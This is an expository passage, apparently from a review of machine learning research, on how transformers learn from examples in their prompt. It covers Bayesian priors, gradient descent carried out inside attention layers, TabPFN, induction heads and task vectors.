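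*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares small transformers with two Bayesian predictors. In one task, the transformers had to predict the next ball drawn from an urn of coloured balls. The first predictor had a prior limited to the urns used in training, and the second had a prior over the whole range from which those urns came. The transformers mostly behaved like one or the other, and more variety in training made them more likely to behave like the second.

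These results partly support the argument. The Bayesian formula doesn't distinguish recognising a rule from learning it, and a network can acquire a prior that extends well beyond its training tasks. The network with the broad prior had not been trained on most of the urns it could handle, so it's hardly accurate to say that it recognised them.

A prior can also extend beyond a list of its rules. The Stanford AI Lab post proposes that a concept may have separate parts, such as grammar and meaning, which a model can combine in new ways. It cites an experiment in which GPT-3 did almost perfectly on an invented task that labelled sports as animals and vegetables as sports. Averaging known patterns also helps. Small transformers that Müller and colleagues trained on wavy curves and sloping straight lines could continue a wavy curve with a slight slope. However, a network trained on curves with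 one step, up or down, couldn't properly follow a curve that went up and then down. Averaging two of the known curves would have given the right shape, but neither fitted the examples well enough to keep much probability.

The argument fails if "broad enough" means covering every possible rule equally. If a learner gives the same prior probability to every way of assigning "yes" and "no" to a set of inputs, it cannot predict the label of the next input, because however many examples it has seen, half of the rules that still fit will assign "yes" and half will assign "no". To generalise from a few examples, a learner needs a prior that heavily favours some rules over others, and it will need more examples to find the rules that its prior disfavours. If each yes-or-no label eliminates half of the remaining probability, 16 examples can raise a rule's probability by a factor of about 65,000,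 so a rule that started at one in a million would still be below 7%.

With a broad prior, the difference between recognising a rule and learning a new one is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on how likely the rule was beforehand and how many examples it takes to find it. Pan and colleagues draw a different distinction, based on whether a model uses the pairing of inputs and labels. The learner that settled on tripling did use the pairing, because swapping the answers to give "3 gives 12" and "4 gives 9" would have ruled tripling out. Wies and colleagues would say that this learner identified the task, because it chose from a list of known rules, but Pan and colleagues wouldn't count what it did as mere recognition.

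## Examples as data for a learning procedure inside the network

The Bayesian theory describes which predictions a network makes but not how it computes them. One proposal is that a transformer runs a learning algorithm on the examples during a forward pass, a single run through its layers from input to prediction. For instance, the layers might fit a straight line to the examples and use it to answer the new question. The line would exist only in the network's activations. Fixed weights don't rule this out in principle, since Hochreiter's recurrent network had already learned new functions with its weights frozen.

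Most of the evidence comes from experiments with numbers instead of text. With numbers, researchers know the best possible answer and can compare a network's predictions with those of standard algorithms.

### Random linear functions

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer on nothing but random linear functions. Each function multiplies 20 input numbers by 20 hidden coefficients and adds up the results:

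f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀.

For every training prompt, the researchers drew new coefficients and new inputs at random. Each prompt listed inputs with their outputs, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The network had the same design as GPT-2 but only 9.5 million weights, and it was trained on no text.

The researchers then tested the trained network on functions it had not seen in training. They compared it with least squares, the standard method for fitting linear functions, which no other method outperforms on this problem. Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the total squared error on the examples. If several sets of coefficients fit the examples perfectly, it chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares.

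With noise-free data, least squares can work out all 20 coefficients from 20 examples, so its error drops to zero. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Fewer than 20 examples are not enough to determine the coefficients, and in that range the transformer did about as well as least squares.

Memorised functions can't explain this. The network saw 32 million sets of coefficients in training, but if it had used the best match among them, its error would have been about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 sets. The best match would then have given an error of about 0.5, yet the network did nearly as well as before. (A network trained on far fewer functions can end up choosing among the ones it knows.)

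The network also handled some prompts unlike its training prompts, such as those with noisy outputs or with a new input from a different region than the examples. Doubling the size of the new input reduced accuracy only slightly.

Separate networks learned harder families of functions. One learned linear functions in which only three of the 20 coefficients mattered, and it beat least squares by exploiting this. Another learned small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. It could learn an unseen tree from 100 examples, while the standard tree-learning algorithms did much worse.

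This is task learning in Pan and colleagues' sense, because only the pairs reveal the coefficients. But each network had trained on a single family of functions, so it started with far more information about its next prompt than a chatbot has. According to *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), least squares fits the definition of an in-context learner, since it takes examples and a new input and returns a prediction. The transformer differs in that it acquired its method through training.

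### A gradient step computed by attention

Garg and colleagues measured how well their network predicts, but not how it computes its predictions. One possibility is that it uses gradient descent. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent.

Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and fit a line y = wx to them. Half the summed squared error is

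L(w) = ½ [(w × 1 − 2)² + (w × 2 − 4)²],

and its slope is

L′(w) = (w × 1 − 2) × 1 + (w × 2 − 4) × 2.

At w = 0 the slope is −2 − 8 = −10. Gradient descent moves w against the slope, so a step of size 0.2 takes it to 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2. The prediction for a new input of 3 is therefore 2 × 3 = 6.

You can get the same prediction without ever writing down w. Since w started at zero, its new value is just 0.2 times the sum of each output multiplied by its input, and multiplying everything by 3 gives

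0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 0.2 × 30 = 6.

Attention computes sums of this kind. In an attention layer, each example's position has a key and a value, and the position making the prediction has a query. The layer multiplies the query by each key to get a score, multiplies each value by its score, and adds up the results. The network's weights determine which parts of the input become keys, values and queries, so they could make each example's input its key, its output its value, and the new input the query.

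| Example | Key | Score (key × query of 3) | Value | Value × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | 6 | 4 | 24 |

The last column adds up to 30. If the layer's final stage multiplies by a fixed 0.2, the output is 6, the same as after the gradient step. The network's weights haven't changed, and w = 2 isn't stored anywhere as a number.

The general proof covers inputs with any number of dimensions and any starting value of w. (It uses the average error over the examples, so the step in this example corresponds to a step size of 0.4 there. The layer in the proof also produces −6, and the network flips the sign at the end.)

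This is linear attention, which uses the scores as they are. Standard transformers first apply the softmax, the same operation that turned similarities into shares of a vote in matching networks. Here it would give the examples weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the output would be about 3.9. The output could never be 6, because an average of 2 and 4 can't be larger than 4. A standard transformer would need some other arrangement to extend the line beyond its examples.

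The step size of 0.2 also happens to be exactly right for these two examples. The examples (1, 2) and (3, 6) follow the same rule, but the same layer would get w = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 6 × 3) = 4 from them and predict 12 for an input of 3, instead of 6. A layer that uses one step size for every prompt can at best use one that works well on average.

With more layers, the network can take several smaller steps. Go back to (1, 2) and (2, 4), and let the step size be 0.1. The first layer then predicts 3 for the new input, as if w were 1. It also subtracts what w = 1 explains from the examples' outputs, which leaves 1 and 2. The next layer does the same calculation with these remainders and adds

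0.1 × (1 × 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 × 3) = 1.5

to the prediction. The total is 4.5, as if w were 1.5. Each further layer halves the remaining distance to 6.

Suitable weights exist, but *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that this leaves open whether training would produce them. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random problems with ten coefficients and ten examples. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best average step size. After a correction for scale, its weights matched the hand-designed ones, and a network with weights halfway between the two sets did equally well. On inputs larger than those in training, its errors grew in the same way as gradient descent's. This is much stronger evidence than a match in accuracy, because the researchers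 could compare the weights themselves.

Networks with several layers did better than ordinary gradient descent run for the same number of steps. They behaved like a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps, which speeds up learning.

In all these experiments, each example's input and output shared one position, whereas in text they occupy separate positions. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with inputs and outputs at separate positions. It matched only one gradient step, apparently because its first layer copied each output to the position of its input. That layer needed the softmax. The researchers expect their results on simplified transformers to explain "a limited part of a complex process".

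### Which algorithm a larger network uses

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared standard transformers with several textbook methods on linear functions with eight coefficients. Prompts with fewer than eight examples were the most informative, because many sets of coefficients then fit the examples perfectly and the methods arrive at different ones. A 16-layer transformer's predictions were very close to those of least squares and clearly different from those of a single gradient step or a nearest-neighbour method.

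The researchers then added random noise to the outputs. With noisy data, the best method is ridge regression, which minimises

Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ|w|².

The extra term penalises large coefficients, and the best λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the coefficients. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), w = 10 / (5 + λ). Without noise, λ is 0 and w is 2. If the noise and the coefficients have equal variance, λ is 1 and w is about 1.67, so the prediction for 3 drops from 6 to 5. The prediction is lower because a learner that expects coefficients near zero should attribute some of the slope in the examples to noise.

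At every noise level Akyürek and colleagues tried, the transformer's predictions were closest to those of ridge regression with the best λ. With that λ, ridge regression gives the same predictions as Bayes' rule for this problem. The Bayesian theory is therefore compatible with the idea of an internal learning algorithm, since running ridge regression is one way to compute a Bayesian prediction.

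The textbook method that best matched a network depended on its number of layers. Single-layer networks were closest to one gradient step, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, even when the data had no noise, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

A match with least squares doesn't identify the algorithm, because gradient descent that starts from zero and takes enough steps reaches the same coefficients. According to *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), transformers learn a second-order method, which also uses how quickly the slope changes. In the example with (1, 2) and (2, 4), the slope changes by 5 for every unit of w, so the ideal step size is 1/5, or 0.2. For (1, 2) and (3, 6), it changes by 10, so the ideal step size is 0.1. A second-order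 method can adjust to each prompt and needs far fewer steps than gradient descent.

Akyürek and colleagues also looked for traces of the calculation inside the network. They trained small separate networks, called probes, to reconstruct two quantities from its activations: the sum of each input times its output, which is 10 for (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the least-squares coefficients. The probes could recover the sum starting around layer 7 and the coefficients starting around layer 12, the same order in which a textbook program would compute them.

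This fits an internal algorithm, but a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. The probes also had to be nonlinear to work well, so they may have done part of the calculation. However, probes for the sum did much worse on a network that was trained on a single fixed function and so had nothing to learn from its prompts.

### Language models trained on text

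Researchers trained all of these networks on the same kind of problem they then tested them on. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that such results are weak evidence about language models. A proof that some weights carry out gradient descent doesn't show that pretraining on text leads to those weights. A network trained only on input-output pairs from one family of functions may also come to depend on the structure of that data.

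Shen and colleagues also compared the hand-designed weights with those of real models. In the design by von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the weights that produce keys and queries would be zero in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. The real model has far fewer weights near zero. This is the least convincing of their arguments, because only certain products of the weight matrices have to match the design, and the matrices themselves can look quite different. Shen and colleagues also followed GPT-J through part of its training. Its ability to use examples stayed about the same while its weights kept changing, so the ability can't depend on one exact set of weights.

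The order of the examples is a bigger problem for the theory. Ordinary gradient descent adds up the errors on all the examples before it takes a step, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news stories in ten different orders, and its predictions changed considerably. When they fine-tuned the model with methods that can depend on order, the order mattered much less than it did in prompting.

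The study then compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model classified 42% of news stories and 49% of film reviews correctly. With 512 examples, it reached 69% and 75%, roughly the same as prompting with a few examples. Switching from prompting to fine-tuning also changed the model's ten most probable next tokens more than reordering the examples in the prompt did.

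These results are good evidence against the 2023 claim by Dai and colleagues that in-context learning is equivalent to implicit fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence against the proposal by von Oswald and colleagues, in which the network fits a small model held in its activations without changing its own billions of weights. Shen and colleagues tried to cover this case by fine-tuning only part of a single layer, but they had to guess which part and could not test every possibility. They also acknowledge that gradient descent might describe in-context learning on some tasks, even if not on all.

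### Examples as an equivalent change of weights

A more recent result applies to any transformer, whatever its training. An attention layer passes its output to a small ordinary network, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix, W. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that changing W can always compensate for deleting the examples from the prompt.

Let a be the attention layer's output for the new input alone, and let a′ be its output when the examples are present. With the examples, the next network computes Wa′. To get the same result without them, the change ΔW must satisfy

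(W + ΔW)a = Wa′,

and the smallest change that does so is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|².

If each of these were a single number, with W = 3, a = 2 and a′ = 4, the network would compute 3 × 4 = 12 with the examples. To get 12 without them, W would have to rise from 3 to 6, since 6 × 2 = 12, and the formula does give a change of 3. In a real network W is a large matrix, but the change has rank one, which means that it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

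Dherin and colleagues extended the result to transformers with many layers. They checked it on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear functions, whose outputs with examples differed from its outputs with altered weights by about a millionth.

The result means that for any one input, some change to the weights would have had exactly the same effect as the examples. This weakens the common claim that prompting differs from fine-tuning because no weights change.

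The equation doesn't imply that the network has learned anything, and the network never computes ΔW. The equation holds for any text in the prompt, including gibberish, and for any weights, including random ones. It also holds if a recurrent network replaces the attention layer. Because it holds so generally, it can't explain why some networks use examples well and others don't.

The change also depends on the new input. If a different input has a = 1 and a′ = 5, W has to rise from 3 to 15 rather than to 6. Fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all later inputs, whereas the equivalence allows a different set for each.

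Dherin and colleagues also write the effect of successive tokens as a series of gradient steps. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they acknowledge that this follows from algebra alone, because you can describe any series of additions to W as gradient steps on some measure of error. With linear attention and suitably chosen weights, that measure is the ordinary squared error, as in the example with (1, 2) and (2, 4).

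Their experiments on trained networks are more informative than the equation. On linear functions, the implied weight changes pointed in nearly the same direction as the changes from fine-tuning on the same examples, and reduced the error at a similar rate. The researchers also looked for a single change that would work for every input. They fitted one to as many as 100 inputs, and it nearly reproduced the effect of the examples on other inputs. A single change that carries over to new inputs is much more like ordinary learning. But the networks were again small transformers trained on linear functions, so the objection from Shen and colleagues applies to them too.

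### Predicting new tables

The same approach has produced TabPFN, a widely used tool for making predictions from tables. Suppose a hospital has a table of 500 patients, with columns for age, blood pressure and whether the patient was readmitted. To predict readmission for new patients, an analyst would normally train a new model on those 500 rows, usually one built from many decision trees. With TabPFN, the analyst puts the 500 rows and the new patients into the input of a transformer, which predicts which of the new patients will be readmitted, using the same weights it uses for every table.

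TabPFN gets its weights from pretraining on artificial tables. Software generates each table from a randomly constructed model of causes and effects, according to *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026). One column might depend on two others through some random rule, while a fourth has no influence. This resembles the training Garg and colleagues used, but with a far wider range of functions. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the first version was trained on millions of such tables to approximate Bayesian inference. The table generator therefore acts as its prior.

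The best-known version of TabPFN is the second, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues presented in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, 2025). It could handle up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes this version as the first model of its kind to outperform carefully tuned decision-tree methods on standard benchmarks.

The latest version came out in September 2026. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives these figures for the growth of the series:

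| Version | Rows | Columns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million for categories, 11 million for numbers |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 million for categories, 58 million for numbers |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

TabPFN-3.5 predicts a category using attention over the labels of the known rows, much like the weighted vote in a matching network. By default, it processes eight rearranged versions of the table and combines the results.

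Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, tested TabPFN-3.5 on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables that ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. TabPFN-3.5 scored 84 points more than TabFM, a similar model from Google, in a tenth of the time. It also scored 130 points more than AutoGluon, a program that trains and combines many models for each table, in a fifth of the time. By the usual Elo formula, TabPFN-3.5 would win about 62% of comparisons with TabFM and 68% with AutoGluon. Two months later, *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) reported that an Amazon model, also pretrained on artificial tables, ranked first among single models on TabArena.

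This is strong evidence that a network with fixed weights can learn from the data in its input. The pretraining tables were artificial, so the network can't have memorised facts about the hospital's patients, and any connection it finds between blood pressure and readmission must come from the 500 rows. *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) makes the same point about TabFM, which predicted changes in companies' earnings more accurately than a fine-tuned language model and several decision-tree methods. TabFM's training data could not have included the companies' later results, though a language model's training text may have.

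TabPFN is very different from a chatbot with three examples in its prompt. Its developers trained it specifically to make predictions from examples in its input, and a table of 500 rows is a 500-shot prompt.

*TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 methods on 94 biomedical datasets. Models like TabPFN were the strongest group overall, but methods trained separately on each dataset stayed competitive and often performed better when computing time was limited. Another comparison found the result stated in its title, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

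The hardest tables for TabPFN-3.5 are those whose new rows differ from the known ones, for example because they come from another hospital or a later year. On the BeyondArena benchmark, neural networks tuned separately for each table outperformed TabPFN-3.5 on such tables and on very large ones. Size explains some of the gap, because many of the tables that span several years are also large. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of the other methods. Prior Labs had changed the artificial tables used in pretraining to include more cases in which the new rows come from a different group.

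## Circuits for using examples, and the training that produces them

TabPFN's developers trained it to use examples, but a language model acquires this ability from ordinary text. Researchers looking for the parts of language models responsible have found some attention heads that continue a repeated pattern and others that produce a compact signal for the task. Experiments on small networks show what kinds of training data lead to each kind of head.

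### An induction head on a repeated sequence

An attention layer contains several attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. An induction head raises the probability of the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared. After "plum desk river plum", for example, it makes "desk" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how this takes two heads in different layers.

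At first, each position in the input holds information only about its own token. A head in one layer adds information about the previous token to each position. The induction head, in a later layer, uses this added information as its keys and the current token, "plum", as its query.

| Position | Token | Added by the earlier head | Matches "plum"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plum | nothing | no |
| 2 | desk | plum | yes |
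| 3 | river | desk | no |
| 4 | plum | river | no |

Only position 2 matches. If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, the softmax gives position 2 a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or about 98%. The head's output is almost entirely a copy of the token at that position, "desk". If "desk" comes next, the same steps favour "river".

This works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so the model must be using the pairing in the prompt. But matching exact repeats isn't enough for a few-shot prompt, because the new input usually differs from all the examples. Olsson and colleagues therefore suggest that induction heads in large models also match similar tokens. At the end of a new film review, such a head would put most of its attention weight on the labels of similar reviews, much like the weighted vote in a matching network.

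They found some heads like this in a model with 13 billion weights. In one test, each line of the prompt paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a digit that labelled the combination of categories. "May goat" would get a 0, "May melon" a 1, "red goat" a 2 and "red melon" a 3. One head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the right combination, and it often skipped lines that shared a word but had a different combination. The head also copied random sequences, so it met the strict definition of an induction head.

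### Evidence from training and from removing heads

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this improvement rose suddenly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The scale is logarithmic, so 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period.

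As expected, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name appears several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so the researchers also intervened. One-layer transformers normally can't form induction heads, because they have no earlier layer to add the previous token. Olsson and colleagues modified the keys so that each could include part of the one before it:

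new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets s between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper ones developed it earlier than before. The researchers also removed individual heads from trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads.

The evidence is strong for these small models. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models, so the evidence there is mostly the timing. They acknowledge that other mechanisms combining several heads could have formed in the same period.

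*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) explains why induction heads form so suddenly. Let δ be how strongly the earlier head favours the previous token, and β how strongly the later head favours a match. Neither head is much use without the other, so at first the main benefit depends on the product βδ. Raising both from 0.1 to 1 makes the product a hundred times larger. In the paper's simplified transformer, slight regularities in the training sequences slowly increase both numbers until they are large enough for the error to drop sharply.

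### A task held in one vector

Induction heads copy particular tokens from the prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a model can also compress the examples into one vector (a list of numbers) that represents the whole task.

Suppose the prompt is "banana → yellow, lime → green, plum →". Each layer of the model updates a vector for every position in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues save the vector for the last arrow at a middle layer. They then give the model a new prompt with no examples, such as "tomato →", and replace the arrow's vector at the same layer with the saved one. If the saved vector represents "give the colour", the model should answer "red". The first prompt ends with a different fruit, plum, so that the saved vector can't contain information about tomatoes.

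In symbols, the hypothesis is that

T(S, x) ≈ f(x; θ(S)).

T is the whole model, S is the set of examples, and x is the new input. The early layers compute the task vector θ(S) from the examples, and the later layers apply it to x without using the examples again.

Hendel and colleagues tested this on 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, using seven open models with up to 30 billion weights. The models kept about 80–90% of their few-shot accuracy with the inserted vector, but reached only 10–20% with neither examples nor a vector.

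The researchers also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt with examples of another.

| Task in the examples | Accuracy on it, with no vector inserted | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on that task, with the vector inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter of the alphabet | 92% | Convert to a capital | 77% |
| Last item in a list | 95% | First item in a list | 78% |
| Past tense of a verb | 96% | "-ing" form of a verb | 95% |

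The models mostly did the vector's task, even though examples of the other task were still in the prompt.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output over many correct few-shot prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which usually made the model do worse, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. If this raised the probability of the correct answer, the head must carry useful information about the task. From GPT-J's 448 heads, they picked the ten with the largest effect. A task's function vector is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs for that task.

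Here is how adding the function vector about a third of the way through the layers changed average accuracy on six tasks:

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only questions that the models answered correctly with ten examples, so they show how much of the few-shot performance the vector recovers. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J an unfinished sentence saying that a word "can be understood as a synonym for" and added the vector for opposites. The model produced the word's opposite 53% of the time, compared with 2% without the vector.

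Most of this looks like the model recognizing a task it already knows. A vector for "name the capital" works on countries that weren't in the examples, so the capitals must come from the weights. Todd and colleagues describe the vector as triggering a procedure in the model. It had little effect when they added it in the last layers, presumably because too few layers remained to carry out the procedure.

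But it isn't pure task recognition in Pan and colleagues' sense, because the pairing of inputs and outputs matters. With shuffled answers, GPT-J got only 39% right, and the vector restored most of the lost accuracy. This makes sense for a task such as finding opposites, because shuffled pairs don't show how the words are related. The model uses the correct pairs to identify a mapping it already has.

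How a model computes the vector is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the examples, but says the process is still poorly understood. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that vectors that form naturally are often weak and mixed with information about the new input. Hendel and colleagues studied only tasks with one-token answers, and caution that harder tasks may need more than one vector.

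### Which heads matter more

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored every head on how well it continued random repeated sequences and on how much it contributed to function vectors. Few heads were in the top 2% on both scores, and seven of the models had none. But heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other.

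This overlap could mislead an experimenter, because removing the best induction heads also removes some that help with function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, keeping the top heads of each kind when they removed the other. They removed heads by replacing their outputs with an average, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size.

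Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues to how each group measured in-context learning. When they compared predictions of the 50th and 500th tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had, removing induction heads did more damage than removing the other kind of head in most of the models. Predicting text better as it gets longer is a different ability from following a few-shot prompt. Model size also matters, since both kinds of head were about equally important for few-shot prompts in the smallest model.

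The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt identified them by their effect on few-shot prompts. They reduced this problem by using different tasks for the final test. But many of those tasks were familiar, so it helps to identify something learned in pretraining. The results don't rule out a larger role for induction heads when the labels are arbitrary.

The two mechanisms also seem to be related. In the Pythia models, which were saved at different stages of training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model develop the more effective one. They haven't tested this by preventing induction heads from forming,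 and some function-vector heads never went through an induction stage.

Because models have induction heads, they might be able to apply a general rule that works equally well for any symbols. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Pythia models with patterns made of random tokens. In one task, the answer was always the token at a fixed position, as in "lamp seven cork → seven". The models could follow such patterns, although they are unlikely to have seen the same random sequences in training. This is good evidence that models do more than repeat what they have memorised.

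However, the models did worse when the patterns used rarer tokens. A rule such as "copy whatever followed this token last time" shouldn't depend on how common the token is. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but less than an independent symbolic algorithm. The models may do worse on rare tokens because they have had less training on them and represent them less distinctly, so a head can't match them as reliably.

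Niu and colleagues also found that the ability developed gradually on complex tasks and more abruptly on simple patterns. They caution that the changes may look abrupt partly because they had few saved copies of each model.

### Data that favours looking at the prompt

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues studied which properties of text lead a model to use its context. They trained transformers on sequences of labelled Omniglot characters. A network can label a character by recalling the label from its weights, which researchers call in-weights learning, or by using a labelled copy of the same character earlier in the sequence.

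The networks learned to use the context when the training data had two properties also found in text. First, the data was bursty, meaning that a character tended to appear several times in one sequence and then not for a long time, as a surname does in news stories. Second, the data included a great many rare characters. Burstiness makes the answer likely to be in the context already, and labels for rare characters are hard to memorise. When a few characters were common and most were rare, the networks could learn both to recall labels for the common ones and to use the context for the others.

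People respond to some of the same features of training data as transformers do. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained 530 people and a set of transformers on the same rule-learning task. They varied how diverse and repetitive the training examples were, then tested whether learners could apply the rule to new cases or recall old ones. People and transformers responded in very similar ways.

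A network that has learned to use its context may not keep doing so. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained transformers for much longer, on data that let them get labels either from the context or by recalling them from their weights. The networks first learned to use the context and then gradually switched to recall. Their training error kept falling throughout, so a developer watching only that figure would not have noticed the switch.

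These experiments used small networks and artificial data. They show that the data can determine which strategy a network ends up using, but they don't show that the leading language models lose the ability to use examples in the prompt in the same way. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy kept rising gradually during training.

### How many tasks a network needs

The number of different training tasks also matters. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on varying numbers of linear functions. Below a certain number, a network treated every prompt as if it came from one of the training functions, and it failed on new ones. Above that number, its predictions were close to those of ridge regression, and it could predict the outputs of functions it had never seen.

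This is a little surprising, because even a long list of training functions is finite, so the best Bayesian strategy for the training data is still to choose among the functions on the list. The networks departed from that strategy, which made them slightly worse on the training functions but much better on new ones.

Gibson and colleagues show what happens inside a network on either side of such a threshold. They trained two-layer transformers on a fixed number, K, of Markov chains, each with ten states and a table of probabilities for moving from the current state to the next. They then tested the networks on sequences from new chains.

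A smaller example shows the strategies a network could use. Suppose the sequence so far is A B A C A B A, and the network has to predict the next state. It was trained on sequences from just two chains. A leads to B 90% of the time in chain 1 and 10% of the time in chain 2, and otherwise leads to C. In both chains, B and C always lead back to A.

| Strategy | Reasoning | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
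| Count states | B is 2 of the 7 states so far | 29% |
| Count transitions | B followed A in 2 of 3 cases | 67% |
| Identify the chain | The sequence favours chain 1 by 9 to 1 | 82% |

The last figure is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1. If the sequence does come from chain 1, identifying the chain gets closest to the true 90% after very few transitions. But a network that only chooses among stored chains can't properly follow a new one, while counting transitions works for any chain if the sequence is long enough. (Gibson and colleagues' networks also had a fourth strategy, which was to identify the chain from the counts of single states.)

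To count transitions, the networks used an induction head, which averages over everything that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. To identify a known chain, they used a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. It turns each neighbouring pair of states into a vector λ and averages these:

φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).

The result, φ, is a task vector. A later part of the network combines it with the current state to predict the next state. When the researchers replaced one chain's vector with another's, the network used the second chain's probabilities.

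Which circuit a network ended up with depended on the number of training chains.

| Training chains | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | To identify the chains it had seen, failing on new ones |
| About 94 to 7,000 | First to count transitions, which worked on new chains, then to identify the training chains instead |
| More than about 7,000 | To count transitions, apparently for good |

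The middle range reproduces the fading that Singh and colleagues saw. Gibson and colleagues interpret it as a form of overfitting, because the network ends up doing better on its training chains and worse on new ones.

Earlier work offered rival explanations for the threshold. Nguyen and Nallamala (2025), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, mention the view that networks generalise because they run out of room to memorise. Their own explanation, judging by the title, is the speed at which networks learn each strategy. Gibson and colleagues' results support both explanations, at different thresholds.

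The lower threshold depends on whether the network memorises the chains before it forms an induction head. With more chains, memorising takes longer, while an induction head takes about the same time to form. At the threshold, among networks that differed only in their random starting weights, some formed an induction head early and others did not form one during the experiment. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain raised it about tenfold.

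The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity, because a small network can store only a limited number of probability tables. The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from how long networks took to start memorising, and another method gave about 5,000. We can't infer from either threshold how many tasks a language model needs, since both would change with the size of the network.

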